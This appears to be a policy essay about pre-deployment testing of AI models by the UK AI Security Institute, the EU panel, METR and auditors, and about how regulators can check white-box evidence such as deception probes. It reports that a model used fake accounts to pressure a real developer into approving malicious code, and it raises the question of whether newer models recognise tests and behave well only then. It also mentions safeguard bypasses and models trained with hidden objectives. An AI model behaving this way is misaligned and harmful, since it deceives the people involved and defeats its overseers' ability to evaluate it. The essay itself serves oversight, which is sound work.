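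Parliament has found the institute harder to reach. In a letter to AISI's director, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had left the committee's July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then proposed a date when MPs would be away. AISI did give evidence in October, on the same day as four AI companies.

### The model AISI didn't test

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without submitting it to AISI first. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that American testers had access.

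*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the closest thing Anthropic gave to an explanation, a blog post saying that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access to others. This doesn't explain why a British government tester couldn't be included. The US government had briefly restricted exports of an earlier Mythos model that summer, so Anthropic may have been acting cautiously, but it didn't say so.

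Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI regained access after 17 days. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but warned against assuming that any such arrangement was permanent (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

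The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper. Narayan told MPs in January that the government's policy is to offer no "running commentary" on which models AISI tests (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In May 2024, a Commons committee wanted ministers to name developers that didn't submit their models, according to a statement republished by Wired-Gov. Ministers could still do this without a new law. The public would then know which models AISI had never examined, and companies would have to explain their refusals.

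Testing a model doesn't give AISI any control over its release either. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a member of the Lords saying that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Mythos and Fable 5 before Anthropic launched them anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models. Finding a way around a safeguard doesn't prove that the launch was wrong, since the company may have fixed the fault or judged it minor, but the company made that judgement and AISI could not overrule it.

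### What a law could change

In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats the lack of statutory access and of independent verification as separate gaps. It recommends action on both, and thinks Britain may need targeted legislation as well as a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

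Access to a model is easily confused with independent verification of a company's claims about it. A right of access might get AISI the activations of a hypothetical model, Kestrel. Independent verification would require someone outside the company to check the claim "our probe found no sign of deception" before an official relied on it. A country could pass a law on access and still end up taking the company's word if no outsider had the time or skill to use the activations.

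In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a new, dedicated regulator with legal powers to compel access for testing and set conditions for a model's release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). AISI could then remain an adviser, which would suit its scientists because a company may be more willing to discuss a failed experiment with people who can't fine it. Narayan defended voluntary testing in August but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

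A British law would have limits because most leading developers are in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledges. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model to British customers, but a company might prefer to lose those customers, or the White House might tell it to refuse. The law would still help in ordinary cases, where a company is free to cooperate but would rather not.

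On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham backed independent verification by experts "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Embedding experts would solve much of the access problem, but they would work for months among people whose claims they were checking. The government would therefore need to rotate them and decide in advance what they could publish.

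### A panel that can raise the alarm

The EU's scientific panel of independent experts has no laboratory, but it has a formal power that AISI lacks. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. The panel must include the facts and its reasons in the alert. The Commission may then investigate, and it can get access to the model through "further appropriate technical means", a phrase that seems broad enough to cover activations.

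The Commission selects up to 60 members for their scientific or technical expertise and appoints them for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of AI providers, publish a declaration of their interests, and take no instructions from anyone. To get information from a company, they have to ask the Commission to request it, and the Commission can decline.

The Commission advertised for panel members in June 2025. There is little public evidence so far of how the panel uses its power to issue alerts, so its independence and speed are still mostly unproven.

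"Reason to suspect" is a sensible standard for white-box evidence because it requires much less than proof. A single flag from a deception probe shouldn't meet it, since most flags may be false alarms when deception is rare. Several confirmed false reports should probably meet it if a steering experiment also suggests that the model knew they were false. The panel could send that evidence to the AI Office without claiming to have found the mechanism, and the office could get the access needed to look for it.

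### Evaluators who publish their evidence

Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, thinks much of the talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because the companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to form hypotheses about the risk, look for creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

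She expects three benefits. Companies could learn one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the industry, who would gain less from fast development than company employees would, could help write safety standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

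An official who receives only an evaluator's conclusion has to trust the evaluator's judgement as well as its honesty. If the evaluator also publishes its error rates and a random sample of cases, an interpretability researcher with no connection to the project can tell the official whether the conclusion follows from them.

Cotra admits that perfect transparency is impossible, because evaluators have limited time and companies will redact commercial secrets. METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Readers still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying.

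METR's next large project showed how serious a problem redaction can be. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

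Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions, which is much better than undisclosed redactions. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other scientists' opinions on that evidence would have been especially useful, but they couldn't see it.

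Anthropic's concern about helping other developers conflicts with Cotra's first benefit, because a detailed account of a company's practices can help rivals build more capable models as well as safer ones. The conflict should be milder for most white-box tests. Knowing how many planted deceptions a probe misses does little to help a competitor build a better model, so a regulator should be reluctant to let a company redact that number.

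### Auditors by 31 December

The United States is going ahead with auditors anyway. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies have to choose their auditors at least a month before minimum standards for their internal controls are due.

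Such an auditor could still do a useful but limited job. If a company has promised to run a deception probe on every new model, the auditor can check that it did, that the test covered the version on sale, and that nobody deleted an unfavorable result. These checks don't show that the probe works, so a regulator who receives a clean audit should ask whether the auditor examined the company's records or the science behind the probe.

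The companies will also choose their own auditors, as factories in Gujarat did, so it would be safer for a public body to assign and pay the auditors.

### Inside the companies

Researchers at AI companies can give regulators information that few others have. They know which failed experiments were left out of system cards. They can also compare versions of a model saved during training and search the training data, as Anthropic did when it found out why Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian.

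*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, shows how much such access can matter. They gave a model a hidden objective, and four teams that didn't know the objective investigated the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the team that could only send prompts did not. Four teams is a very small sample, and the training data may have helped more than the weights, but an outsider who can only send prompts is clearly at a disadvantage.

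An insider could help to resolve a recent dispute between AISI and Anthropic. In an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Both organisations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested. But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

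Anthropic could repeat its Sonnet 4.5 steering experiment on the newer models. If they still behaved well, that would be some evidence for better training. If they behaved much worse, and random changes of the same size to the activations didn't have a similar effect, recognition would look more likely.

A regulator doesn't have to rely on Anthropic's account of the result. AISI could choose the scenarios and write down beforehand which outcomes would support each explanation. Anthropic could then run the experiment on its own computers while an AISI scientist watched and kept the raw output.

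Regulators could check routine results by repeating a random sample. Suppose a company reports 100 test results and has misstated ten of them. An inspector who repeats 20 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one error. If the company has misstated only one, the chance falls to 20%. So the inspector should always repeat the few results that a release depends on and sample the rest at random.

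The regulator can also test the company's team. An outsider could train hidden behaviours into some copies of a model, leave other copies alone, and ask the team to say which are which. Without the untouched copies, a team that flagged every copy would get a perfect score.

### Matching the setting to the task

A scientist on the regulator's own staff should usually be the one to explain an interpretability method to officials, who can then ask basic questions without embarrassment and follow up the next day. If the tool is new, the scientist will need help from its inventors, who often work at a company, and should also talk to someone who has tried to make it fail.

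Checking a company's claim suits an outside evaluator with access, preferably one the regulator has chosen and paid. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A regulator who had read only Anthropic's report could have missed that possibility.

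The terms an evaluator works under matter as much as its skill. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written with access only to Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR's eleven-week assessment had far more access, but most of its best evidence was redacted. Readers of either review got an outside opinion without the full evidence from a deep investigation. A regulator that commissions a review can ask for more, such as a complete copy for its own scientists and a public version that includes the error rates.

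A government body should lead the investigation of an incident, because it can act within days and, in the EU, has the legal power to demand evidence. Its first order should be to preserve the transcripts and the exact version of the model, including its weights and the software needed to run it. Investigators can then recompute the activations by feeding the saved text back through the model. They couldn't do this in the Hugging Face case because nobody could run the main model.

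Government scientists may end up investigating their own work, as AISI's would have if they had investigated Mythos 5's targeting of a real developer during AISI's test. Someone else should lead such investigations, with AISI's staff as witnesses.

A standing panel is the best place to draft a standard. The work is slow, affects every company and involves judgements about risk and cost, so it benefits from a broad membership and published reasons. Company researchers can give evidence but not vote, and ministers or the regulator still decide how much risk is acceptable.

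To recommend a maximum rate of missed deception, the panel will also need evidence from companies and evaluators, who have figures on the rates good teams now achieve. A regulator that wants a standard for white-box tests in 2028 should therefore start requiring companies to publish their error rates in 2027.
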